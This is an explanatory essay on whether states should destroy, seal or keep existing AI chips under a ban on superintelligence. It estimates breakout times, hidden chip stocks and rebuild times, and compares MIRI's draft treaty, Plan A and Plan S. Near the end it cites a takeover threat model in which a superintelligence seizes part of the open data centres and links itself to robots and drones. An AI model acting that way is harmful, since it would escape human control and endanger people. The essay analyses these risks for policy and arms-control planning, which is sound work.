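# Destroying or keeping the world's AI chips under a ban on superintelligence

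## What to do with existing AI chips under a ban

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors specialised for training and running large AI models. Companies usually install them by the thousand in data centres. Several groups want states to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think nobody yet knows how to build it safely. No such ban is in force. If states agreed on one, they would have to decide whether to destroy the existing chips, keep them under guard, or do some of each.

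The decision is difficult because the same chip can do both lawful and forbidden work. If a state destroys its chips, it cannot return to AI development quickly or quietly. Keeping them lets it continue using today's AI and resume development once the parties lift the ban, and may leave it better able to respond if a rival cheats, but it also leaves the state with the main thing it would need to break the ban itself.

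### What the chips do, and why a ban would act on them

A modern AI model consists largely of weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. During training, chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the weights a little at a time. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights to answer a question or carry out a task without changing them. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training took, but a popular model gives so many answers that inference also occupies large numbers of chips. The same chips can do both jobs, so an inspector cannot tell which one they are doing just by seeing that they are running.

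The most detailed draft of a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The draft limits training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, which is the usual measure. It would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By the paper's figures, training the open model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could not lawfully repeat that run.

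The number of chips largely determines how long a training run takes. Analysts count different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and might sustain 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 10,000 would need about three days.

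Chips are easier to control than software, data or researchers, which a ban could also cover. Code can cross a border in seconds, and researchers take their ideas with them when they move. AI chips are expensive, bulky in the quantities that matter, and need a lot of power and cooling. They also come through a narrow supply chain. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

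Chip controls weaken as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing required falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today. Stored chips would therefore become more dangerous every year, which counts against keeping them. Algorithmic progress is the main reason the MIRI draft restricts AI research as well as hardware, a step its authors say they dislike.

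A second weakness is that limits on training come too late if, when the ban begins, a model already exists that is dangerous merely to run or that can largely automate AI research. Inspectors would then have to control inference too. Scher and colleagues say that their framework concentrates on training and that states need to stop before such a model exists. They wrote in November 2025, so any government that takes up the draft would have to check again that no such model exists before it let any data centre stay on.

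### Who might break the ban, and how fast

The debate repeatedly refers to breakout time and rebuild time. Breakout time is how long an actor would take to develop a dangerous AI system after deciding to break the ban. Rebuild time is how long it would take to make a new stock of chips after the old one is gone. An actor that still has working chips needs time only for research and training, while an actor without chips must first make, buy or steal them. The other parties care about whether they can notice a breach and act on it before the breakout time runs out.

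Defectors differ in what they have and what they need to hide, so a measure that stops one kind may not stop another.

A member state could cheat by declaring most of its chips, hiding the rest and running a covert project on them. Destroying the declared chips would leave the hidden ones intact and increase their share of the world's remaining AI capacity. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports an estimate that a determined search by the United States and China would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A hidden 1.5 per cent would be small compared with the declared chips if those were still running, but it would be the largest AI capacity in the world if they were all destroyed. This is the best reason for keeping some chips, though it only holds if they can be used to counter the cheating state.

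Destruction works better than inspection against a state that openly leaves the agreement. Such a state can seize the declared chips on its own soil, and inspectors can report the seizure but cannot prevent it. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, during which the other parties may act to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. A government that has decided to race for superintelligence may not wait out the year. The history of arms control gives some reason to plan for a state leaving. According to Astral Codex Ten, the START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

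A state that never joins the ban declares nothing, admits no inspectors, and keeps its chips whatever the members do with theirs. The members' choice still affects what chips it can buy or steal from them, and whether they have any AI capacity of their own to counter it. The MIRI draft argues that a deal between the United States and China without global enforcement would last only until the next closest actor caught up, probably in a couple of years. It therefore proposes export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed by sanctions, and as a last resort allows narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

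A private group is the weakest of the four potential defectors. It cannot build a chip factory, and a large data centre would give it away, so it has to smuggle chips, steal them, or work with a few at a time. The MIRI draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A cluster of that size cost around $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Whether such a group is dangerous depends mostly on how far algorithms have improved. A large guarded stock matters to it chiefly as a target for theft, and a working factory as a possible source of diverted chips.

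### The options, from mildest to most drastic

The mildest option is to let the chips keep doing permitted work under inspection. People would keep the AI services they already use, and the owners would keep most of their investment. The MIRI draft requires a facility to shut down if inspectors cannot verify what its chips are doing. It also lets the inspecting body limit how fast the chips exchange data, since large training runs depend on fast links. The drawback is that these chips are already powered, cooled and networked, so nobody could break out of the ban faster than the operator of such a site.

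States could instead switch the chips off and seal them, keeping them as a reserve for use only under agreed conditions. Inspection would be much easier, because a sealed hall should draw no power and any activity there would be a breach. But states would give up nearly all the everyday value of the chips, and sealing them would add less to breakout time than one might hope, since whoever controls the building can cut the seals and turn the power back on.

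A third approach is to place or build the chips so that they would be destroyed if a state broke the agreement, for instance by putting each side's data centres within the other's reach. This is called mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine. It is meant to deny the chips to a state that leaves the agreement, and does little about undeclared chips.

Destroying the chips goes further, because it permanently prevents anyone from using the declared stock. How long this would delay a defector depends on the factories. Production of AI chips has grown so quickly that a common objection to tracking existing chips is that new ones will soon far outnumber them. If the factories stay open and a defector can get the new chips, destroying the declared stock may eliminate only a few years' worth of production.

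The most drastic option is to destroy the chips, the factories that make them, and perhaps the machines that equip the factories. Scher and colleagues, who do not propose this, say it might then take a country "a decade or more" to build the infrastructure it needed. Destroying the factories would also affect more than AI, because plants that make advanced AI chips also make processors for phones and ordinary computers.

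States need not treat every chip the same way. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the slowdown plan described below, lists "GPU arms control" among the ideas that deserve to be worked out in full (Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*; GPU, or graphics processing unit, here means an AI chip). Countries would limit their stock of chips or the flow of new ones, much as earlier treaties limited missiles. Under such limits, they could destroy some chips, seal others and run the rest.

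### Three proposals that recur, and "Plan S"

The MIRI draft of November 2025 would keep existing AI chips under monitoring. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate the chips, move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, and track how the chips are used there. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close. The draft provides for supervised destruction of chips but does not make it the general rule. In response to the objection that keeping the chips makes breakout time too short, the draft concedes the point about time but argues that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough. This argument relies more on hope about how governments will act than on findings about hardware. The draft says that its more permissive design is partly meant to preserve the use of existing AI and make the agreement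 easier to accept.

Some campaigners reject that compromise. Their proposal, which gained attention in 2026, is to dismantle the compute supply chain by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under an international commitment with mutual checks. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people above the market price to hand in stray chips. Supporters argue that the supply chain is almost entirely in the United States and allied countries, that consumers would lose little apart from AI, and that the alternative is ever closer surveillance as dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build. They also expect the measure to become less effective with every year of delay, as chips and chipmaking skills spread. The proposal has not yet been drafted as a treaty. The economic cost depends largely on which production lines would close and which could keep making parts for phones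 and laptops, and the proposal does not specify this.

The third proposal is a managed slowdown rather than a ban. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its forecast *AI 2027*, published "Plan A", a scenario set out in *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. They take joint control of new chips, locate the old ones, and put them all in data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep building more capable AI under a capability limit that both governments raise together, with a long pause at about the level of the best human experts. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether but can slow it until the world is ready.

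Plan A therefore lets the stock of chips grow, and relies on mutually assured compute destruction to keep the deal in place. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that if the deal failed, everyone could turn a far larger stock of chips to AI research at once, and progress could be faster and more dangerous than it would have been without a slowdown. The objection applies, on a smaller scale, to any plan that stores working chips.

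In the same debate, "Plan S" means shutting development down. Larsen defines it as a halt to all progress at the frontier of AI capability, intended to last at least a few years, with variants that differ in what would allow work to resume, such as progress in making AI safe, reliable lie detectors, or the enhancement of human intelligence. The definition does not cover what happens to the chips. A Plan S could keep every chip in a warehouse or dismantle the factories, and these options would leave a defector in very different positions.

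The AI Futures Project said in the discussion under its launch post that Plan S is a serious proposal and might even be better than its own Plan A. In the same discussion, a contributor to the scenario argued for a variant of Plan A that heavily restricts the supply of computing, and guessed that in many possible futures these restrictions alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

### Why a pause and a permanent ban value reversibility differently

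Some campaigners, such as the civil resistance group Stop AI, want governments to prohibit smarter-than-human AI permanently. For them, the ability to resume development has no value, and a long rebuild time is only an advantage. They might still keep some chips to run ordinary AI services or to defend against anyone who breaks the ban.

A pause is meant to end, and how to resume development is part of the agreement. The MIRI draft describes such a pause, though it could last decades. Its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a safety field with years of demonstrated success, agreement among experts that its methods work, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. If the chips were destroyed and took ten years to rebuild, that would double the wait for parties who expect to meet such conditions in ten years. It would add a fifth to the wait if they expect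 to need fifty years, and the rebuilding could begin before the conditions are fully met.

How long a pause can safely last is in dispute. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons for finishing within a decade or two: the agreement may collapse, a covert project may succeed using hidden chips, and better technology may make dangerous training possible on ordinary academic hardware. Someone persuaded by these reasons will want to keep chips in order to use the time well. But the risk of collapse is also a reason not to keep them, because chips kept for a quick lawful return to AI development could also be used for an unlawful one. If the agreement is likely to collapse, it matters a great deal which chips its members hold when it does.

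The ban might also turn out to be a mistake, because the danger was smaller than its supporters thought or because some other disaster makes advanced AI worth its risks. Even a supporter of a permanent ban should give that possibility some weight. It is a reason to make sure AI development can resume, but a weaker reason to make sure it can resume within weeks. Development could still resume if the chips were destroyed, though replacing them would take time and money.

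### The political position in December 2026

Governments are far from making any of these choices. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents after a September summit in Washington. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that Washington had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week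 and that the presidents are due to meet again in mid-December.

The Trump administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. An official statement about rules for "super intelligence" may therefore concern systems already in use, and does not necessarily imply any limit on building the kind of AI that a ban would forbid.

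## Estimating how fast a defector could build a banned system

The case for destroying chips depends on how much longer a defector would then need. Part of the answer comes from a simple division:

Run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

Only part of a chip's peak speed is useful, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, which gives about 10^15 useful FLOP per second. They call this realistic but optimistic. At the 16-bit rate of about 4 × 10^14, every run would take two and a half times as long.

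At the faster rate, 16 chips need 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring would start under the MIRI draft, and two years for 10^24, the level it forbids. The draft sets its limit on unmonitored clusters at 16 chips for this reason. With 100,000 chips, 10^24 FLOP takes about three hours and 10^27 takes about 116 days. The draft gives its members 120 days to declare their chips and move them into monitored facilities, so a data centre of that size could finish a run a thousand times the limit before the deadline.

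| H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| 500,000 | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| 5 million | 3 minutes | 2.3 days |

The larger figures are idealised because they assume that all the chips work as one machine. Each chip does less useful work when the links are slow or the chips are spread across several buildings. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how much training a dangerous system would take. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and set their limit low because of it. Here, the figure of 10^27 is only a fixed reference point for comparing stocks of chips.

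### What better algorithms do to the answer

The MIRI draft assumes that the computing required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^24 in five years, a 243-fold reduction. The 100,000 chips would then finish in 11 hours instead of 116 days, and 10,000 chips in five days instead of three years. Sixteen chips would need about eight years instead of about 2,000, which is still impractical.

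Small changes in the assumed rate greatly change the result. Over five years, the computing requirement would fall by a factor of 32 if it halved each year, but by a factor of 100,000 if it fell tenfold each year, in which case 16 chips could do the work in a week. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might get no warning of the next such idea.

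A ban that also covered research should slow this down. In a separate post on covert projects, a member of MIRI's governance team guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the current rate. Over five years they would then improve by a factor of about six rather than 243, and the 100,000 chips would still need 19 days. The author calls these uncertain gut estimates. If they are roughly right, restricting research could matter as much as removing a large part of the chip stock.

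It is less clear whether taking away chips would itself slow the research. The same post describes early work which found that researchers had developed about two thirds of recent AI innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. On that evidence, limits on chips would block only about a third of new ideas. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post says instead that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Both could be right if people find ideas on small clusters but most of the gain appears only in large runs. A defector with few chips could then collect promising methods but could not tell which of them work at full size.

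### From run time to breakout time

Before the final training run, a defector has to gather data, test ideas on smaller models, and spend computing on runs that fail. Any estimate of the defector's speed has to count this earlier work. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes nine times as much computing as the final run. A project whose final run takes 10^27 FLOP then needs 10^28 in total, and 100,000 chips would take a little over three years instead of the 116 days needed for the final run alone.

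The supply of skilled people also limits how fast a defector could move. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and reports a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier work. A state could probably assemble such a team, but a criminal group would find it much harder, even if it had the chips.

A defector could, however, start from an existing model. According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP in training by mid-2025, and developers had openly released the weights of many of them. Inspectors cannot recall the released copies. Training an existing model further takes far less compute than building it again, which is why the draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training. Sixteen chips would reach that limit in about ten weeks.

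Existing models can also help with the research. The MIRI post said that, as far as its author knew, AI was not yet good enough to drive progress, but warned that verification would become harder once it was. In a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. A defector with a model that can do such work could use its chips to run AI researchers, so its breakout time would depend heavily on the best model it has when it starts.

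Plan A tries to combine these factors into one estimate. As Astral Codex Ten reports it, a state that hid 1.5 per cent of the world's computing would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. This is far longer than the 23 days that one table gives for 500,000 chips to finish a very large run, because the state would also have to do the research. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development. The project therefore has a two-hundredth of the computing that everyone else had been using to make progress, and Plan A treats computing as a main driver of progress.

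The estimate also depends on what the project can learn from others. One Plan A author guesses that 38 per cent of all capability progress would reach covert projects if companies had to publish their methods, and 7 per cent if they kept them strictly secret. Under a ban there should be much less new progress to leak. The same author still puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20 per cent. So "over a decade" is a central guess, with a substantial chance that a defector would need much less time.

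Some critics think this approach overrates chips. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, one commenter expects researchers will probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another critic of the plan points to the human brain, which by one estimate does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, about the same as a single H100. Estimates for the brain vary enormously, and knowing that an efficient design exists is not the same as knowing how to build it. Still, if such an algorithm appeared, even 16 chips could be too many, and whether states had destroyed or kept the rest would make little difference.

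Authorities could try to measure breakout time directly. MIRI discusses a closely supervised "shadow" project that would test how far a team could get with only as many chips as a covert project might have. The post expresses mixed feelings about the idea. It resembles ordinary security testing, but it would also mean doing the forbidden research to find out how dangerous it is.

### How many chips exist, and where

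Nobody keeps an official register of AI chips. The best public estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, which bases them on company earnings, disclosures, analysts' reports and news coverage (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts it at 17.1 million.

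These figures date quickly because total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson of Epoch AI in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports a count by Epoch AI from the summer of 2026, which found that just over 60 giant data centres have a combined capacity of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed total. That implies a much larger world stock than the figures above, about 44 million, though the true figure for July was probably lower because the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

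A second method gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. If it ended that year at 20 million, about 13 million were added during the year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, 2026 would add some 33 million, bringing the total to a little over 50 million by the end of the year. The calculations below use 50 million, which could easily be wrong by a third.

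The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何 2026) reports an Epoch AI analysis of customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. The United States acquired 72 per cent of the capacity added worldwide since 2022, and 78 per cent of that added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only about 10 per cent of the capacity, because it relies more on weaker chips. A treaty that counted chips rather than capacity would therefore overstate China's share, putting it at about 18 per cent instead of 10.

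The Chinese figure is less certain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. The gap between the low and high estimates is roughly two thirds of that total, so an American negotiator would have a very uncertain count. Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, which could find and declare them if it wanted to.

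Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. This would make an honest declaration easier, since five companies could account for most of the stock. The US government also has legal power over the owners of most of the world's AI chips, though which chips a country can physically seize depends on where the data centres are.

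### How many chips could stay hidden

According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks about 99 per cent of the computing that matters for AI is in large data centres that owners could declare. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect that those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

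Plan A reaches its figure of 98.5 per cent by assuming that the giant data centres are too large to hide, and that investigators can trace most of the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Its covert project supplement estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing, with a median of roughly 0.5 per cent. This supposes that China began a year before the agreement and did the job well, and that the United States also carried out its side competently. The estimate covers what China could take without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, so American officials might strongly suspect much smaller diversions.

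The 1.5 per cent in the popular account is therefore close to a worst case. The team disagreed while writing the supplement and describes its uncertainty as substantial. One member thinks a covert American project could probably divert about as much, though the team has studied that case less closely.

MIRI's author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but says that nobody knows. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) instead uses public production figures, and traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. It expects that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster, since those chips may well belong to many owners with nothing to hide. The paper judges that a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be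 hard to conceal, but that inspectors could never rule one out with full confidence.

With a stock of 50 million, Plan A's range is 50,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a median of 250,000. MIRI's guess overlaps with most of that range. The two groups want very different policies, so their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but neither estimate is based on a test, since nobody has yet tried to count every AI chip in a country that was trying to hide some.

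Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so percentages can mislead. Half a per cent of the 2025 stock is 100,000 H100-equivalents, while half a per cent of the 200 million projected by 2029 in Plan A's scenario is a million. To leave only 100,000 hidden in 2029, inspectors would have to cut the share they miss to a tenth of what it was in 2025. This is a strong reason to agree on a count early, even if the decision about destruction comes later.

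The hidden stock should shrink with time, because chips wear out and investigators keep looking. MIRI's author knows of no good estimate of how fast chips fail. But wear helps only if the ban on research holds. Even if half the hidden chips broke within five years, a threefold yearly gain in algorithms over the same period would outweigh the loss more than a hundred times over.

### Three cases compared

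The table applies the formula to the stocks of chips a defector might have. The last column uses the invented assumption from above that the whole project takes ten times as much computing as its final run.

| What the defector has | H100-equivalents | Final run of 10^27 FLOP | Whole project of 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared stock seized by the United States | 36 million | 8 hours | 3 days |
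| Declared stock seized by China | 5 million | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| One giant data centre of average size | 200,000 | 58 days | 19 months |
| Hidden stock, Plan A median | 250,000 | 46 days | 15 months |
| Hidden stock, MIRI's low guess | 10,000 | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| Factories only | None at first | Build time plus run time | Build time plus run time |

If a host seized its declared stock, the number of chips would no longer limit how fast it could build a banned system. No developer could run 36 million chips as one machine or finish a research programme in three days. The defector would have to wait for its researchers to design experiments and learn from them, which might take months, or less if its AI models could do much of this work. Destroying half of a stock this size would barely change the breakout time, so the parties would have to remove nearly all of the chips to lengthen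 it much.

Seizure would also favour the United States, which could take about seven times as much as China. The gap between their largest sites is even wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia has roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye expect the Huawei site to stay far behind until at least 2028. The Chinese government would therefore have good reason to worry about an agreement that left every declared chip in place. The American government might reply that 5 million chips are already more than enough.

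On the illustrative figures, a defector with only hidden chips would need more than a year to build a banned system at Plan A's median estimate. It would also have to make the chips work together without attracting attention, a difficulty the formula leaves out. But the range matters more than the median. The whole project would take 32 years at MIRI's low guess and about five months at Plan A's upper bound. The case for keeping some chips also depends on a separate question, which is how much such a project could gain once everyone else had given up theirs.

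The third case looks safest, but how safe it is depends on what has happened to the factories. At the estimated rate for 2026, the world makes about 90,000 H100-equivalents a day, enough to replace all the chips that existed at the end of 2025 in about seven months. A defector would not control all of this output. TSMC makes most of it, and Huawei's share of the world's capacity is small but growing, as Stanford HAI notes. But working factories with 1 per cent of the 2026 output would supply 100,000 H100-equivalents in less than four months. Destroying the chips while leaving the factories open would therefore delay a state that has factories by months. A state without any would be delayed for as long as the others refused to supply it.

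Scher and colleagues suggest the longest estimate, a decade or more if both the chips and the supply chain are gone. They offer it as a judgement and show no calculation. It is plausible, because a country would have to recreate the tools and the suppliers' skills as well as the buildings. But it could be an overestimate for a government that still had the engineers and the plans and would accept older, less efficient chips.

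A long rebuild time protects the parties only if they also restrain research, because algorithms might keep improving during the rebuilding. At the present rate of threefold gains a year, ten years of progress would cut the computing needed by a factor of about 59,000, and a run that takes 10^27 FLOP today would then take 16 H100s about 12 days. The defector could use any small clusters that had survived, without building a new factory. If research went at a third of the present rate, the factor would be only about 39, and the same run would still take 10,000 H100s a month.

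### Aiming for a breakout time of two to three years

A September 2026 proposal would have the parties agree on a minimum breakout time. It is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, whose limits on enrichment aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The proposal sets a minimum of two to three years between what the agreement permits and AI that can either improve itself without human help or carry out a biological attack on people.

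The author wants the true breakout time to be at least a year because governments react slowly. The margin is deliberately wide because the author expects any estimate to be far off. It would be better to aim for three years than for one, because if the estimate were three times too long, the true time would still be a year rather than four months.

Parties could reach the target breakout time by forbidding the most capable models, or by allowing those models and holding fewer chips. In the author's example, permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with a given cap on chips might leave the same breakout time as permitting an older and weaker model with twice the cap. If someone leaked a better algorithm, the parties would tighten one of the two limits. This is the most useful part of the idea for anyone deciding what to do with chips, because it treats the size of the stock as one of several limits they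 can adjust and gives them a basis for choosing that size.

By the formula, if a dangerous system took 10^28 FLOP to build, a defector with about 160,000 H100-equivalents would need two years, and one with about 105,000 would need three. After one year of threefold algorithmic progress, the most it could hold and still need that long would fall to about 53,000 and 35,000. Plan A's median estimate of a hidden Chinese stock is above all four numbers, so on these assumptions the parties would miss the target even if they destroyed every declared chip. Nobody knows whether 10^28 or 10^29 FLOP is closer to the truth. At 10^29, the first two limits would be 1.6 million and 1.05 million, well above the hidden stock.

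Inspectors in Iran could make more reliable estimates because they could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, and each kilogram took about as much work to enrich as the last. In AI, each advance can speed up the next, so the second half of the work may go much faster than the first. The proposal acknowledges this and offers the wide margin as the answer. Iran also had no bomb when it signed, whereas the chips and the capable models already exist.

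The author believes AI developers are only one to two years from fully self-improving AI at present rates, which is less than the proposed minimum. The proposal therefore calls for destroying the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6. That would set everyone back only to the level of the best openly released models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind. Strict limits on chips might make up the difference, since the estimate of one to two years is for companies with millions of chips, and a defector with a few hundred thousand should be slower.

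A breakout time of two years also gives the other parties less than two years to respond if they do not notice a covert project when it begins. If they took 18 months to discover it, they would have six months left to agree on a response and carry it out. The estimates of hidden chips leave detection time more uncertain than response time.

Finally, the parties would have to keep tightening the limits as algorithms improved, perhaps for decades. They could use the procedure in the MIRI draft, which lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, though the change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the council, so either could block a reduction that the other thought urgent.

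## What retained chips could do against a defector

Retained chips are a hedge only if the other parties could do something useful with them after catching a defector. Those parties could threaten to resume development, try to overtake the defector, defend themselves with today's models, or offer access to the chips in a bargain. Some of these uses need a few thousand chips, and others might need tens of millions.

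### The relative-advantage argument

The best argument for keeping chips is that they would limit the advantage a covert project could gain. A member of the Plan A team made this argument online, after a reader asked why governments willing to go as far as Plan A would not simply dismantle the chip supply chain. The team member replied that dismantling it might be as good or better, but that a covert project with 100,000 chips might then gain a great geopolitical advantage, because everyone else would have none. Under Plan A it would gain little, because everyone else would have far more. The team member imagined that by 2040 talks on restarting AI development are going nowhere, and the covert project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. The team member did not think it obvious how such a situation would turn out.

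Using the working figure of 50 million H100-equivalents, the rest of the world would have 500 chips for each one in a covert project of 100,000. If the parties destroyed 99 per cent of their stock, the ratio would fall to five to one, and at 99.8 per cent the two sides would be equal. The lead would also shrink if the covert project improved its algorithms while everyone else obeyed a ban on research. A hundredfold improvement would reduce the lead in effective computing power to five to one, even if the parties kept all their chips.

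Scher and colleagues' point about absolute numbers is an objection to the whole argument. A covert project with 100,000 chips would need about three years to reach 10^28 FLOP whether the rest of the world had 50 million chips or none. By 2029, a covert project could be much faster. According to the discussion under *additional research for plan a*, a post about the scenario's open questions, the Plan A team's median estimate of the hidden stock at the start of the deal was 1.5 million chips. That many chips would reach 10^28 FLOP in 11 weeks.

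If the danger is that someone builds a superintelligence nobody can control, the absolute number of chips a defector has determines how soon that could happen, and other people's chips help only if they can use them to stop it. The ratio of the defector's chips to everyone else's matters more if the danger is that one state uses AI to dominate the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from a lesser advantage that would let a state subdue its adversaries without undermining their nuclear deterrent. Its example is an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A cheating state might get that lesser advantage just by running good existing models on 100,000 hidden chips while its rivals had none. The relative-advantage argument is most convincing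 in this case, but it only shows that the others need enough chips to run comparable models, which is far fewer than 50 million.

The reader who had proposed dismantling the supply chain was less afraid of covert projects. This reader thought that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chipmaking machines would probably not want to try one, and that spies were more than 70 per cent likely to find any that existed, after which someone would bomb it. The reader also argued that a superintelligence in a world without chips or robots would have to build them first, where people could see it happening. Under Plan A, it could take over a few per cent of the huge open data centres and connect itself to existing robots and drones.

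Another participant answered that fear does not remove the incentive to cheat. Each country can gain power by building AI a little stronger than would be best for everyone. If both countries are very afraid of AI, they will agree on a lower limit, but each will still be tempted to exceed it.

The 70 per cent estimate is a guess, and it leaves up to a 30 per cent chance of missing a project that might kill everyone. The point about robots and data centres seems stronger, because it means a large stock of running chips could help the defector's AI as well as its opponents.

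In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that anyone who thinks a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the main AI projects to get there much sooner, probably in a few months. So people who want to keep chips because they are very worried about hidden projects should be at least as worried about what the retained chips could do if a government seized them.

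### Overtaking a covert project

Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to a shutdown partly because the open projects never stop under it, so governments can adjust the projects' speed to keep them ahead of any covert project. Kokotajlo adds that the open projects should still go fairly slowly, because a covert project would probably be stealing much of its progress from them. Under a full shutdown, no lawful project would be ahead of a covert one, and a large covert project would eventually build something dangerous.

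Chips in storage do not restore this advantage. The parties would have to start their own project when they discovered the defector's, which might be nearly finished by then. The table shows how many chips they would need to finish at the same time as the defector if they started from nothing and also needed 10^28 FLOP.

| Time the defector still needs | H100-equivalents needed to draw level | Share of a 50 million stock |
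|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 160,000 | 0.3% |
| 12 months | 320,000 | 0.6% |
| 6 months | 630,000 | 1.3% |
| 1 month | 3.8 million | 7.6% |

On these assumptions, the parties could destroy more than 90% of the world's AI chips and still have enough to catch up with a defector that was only a month from finishing. So the hope of overtaking a defector is a poor reason to keep all of them.

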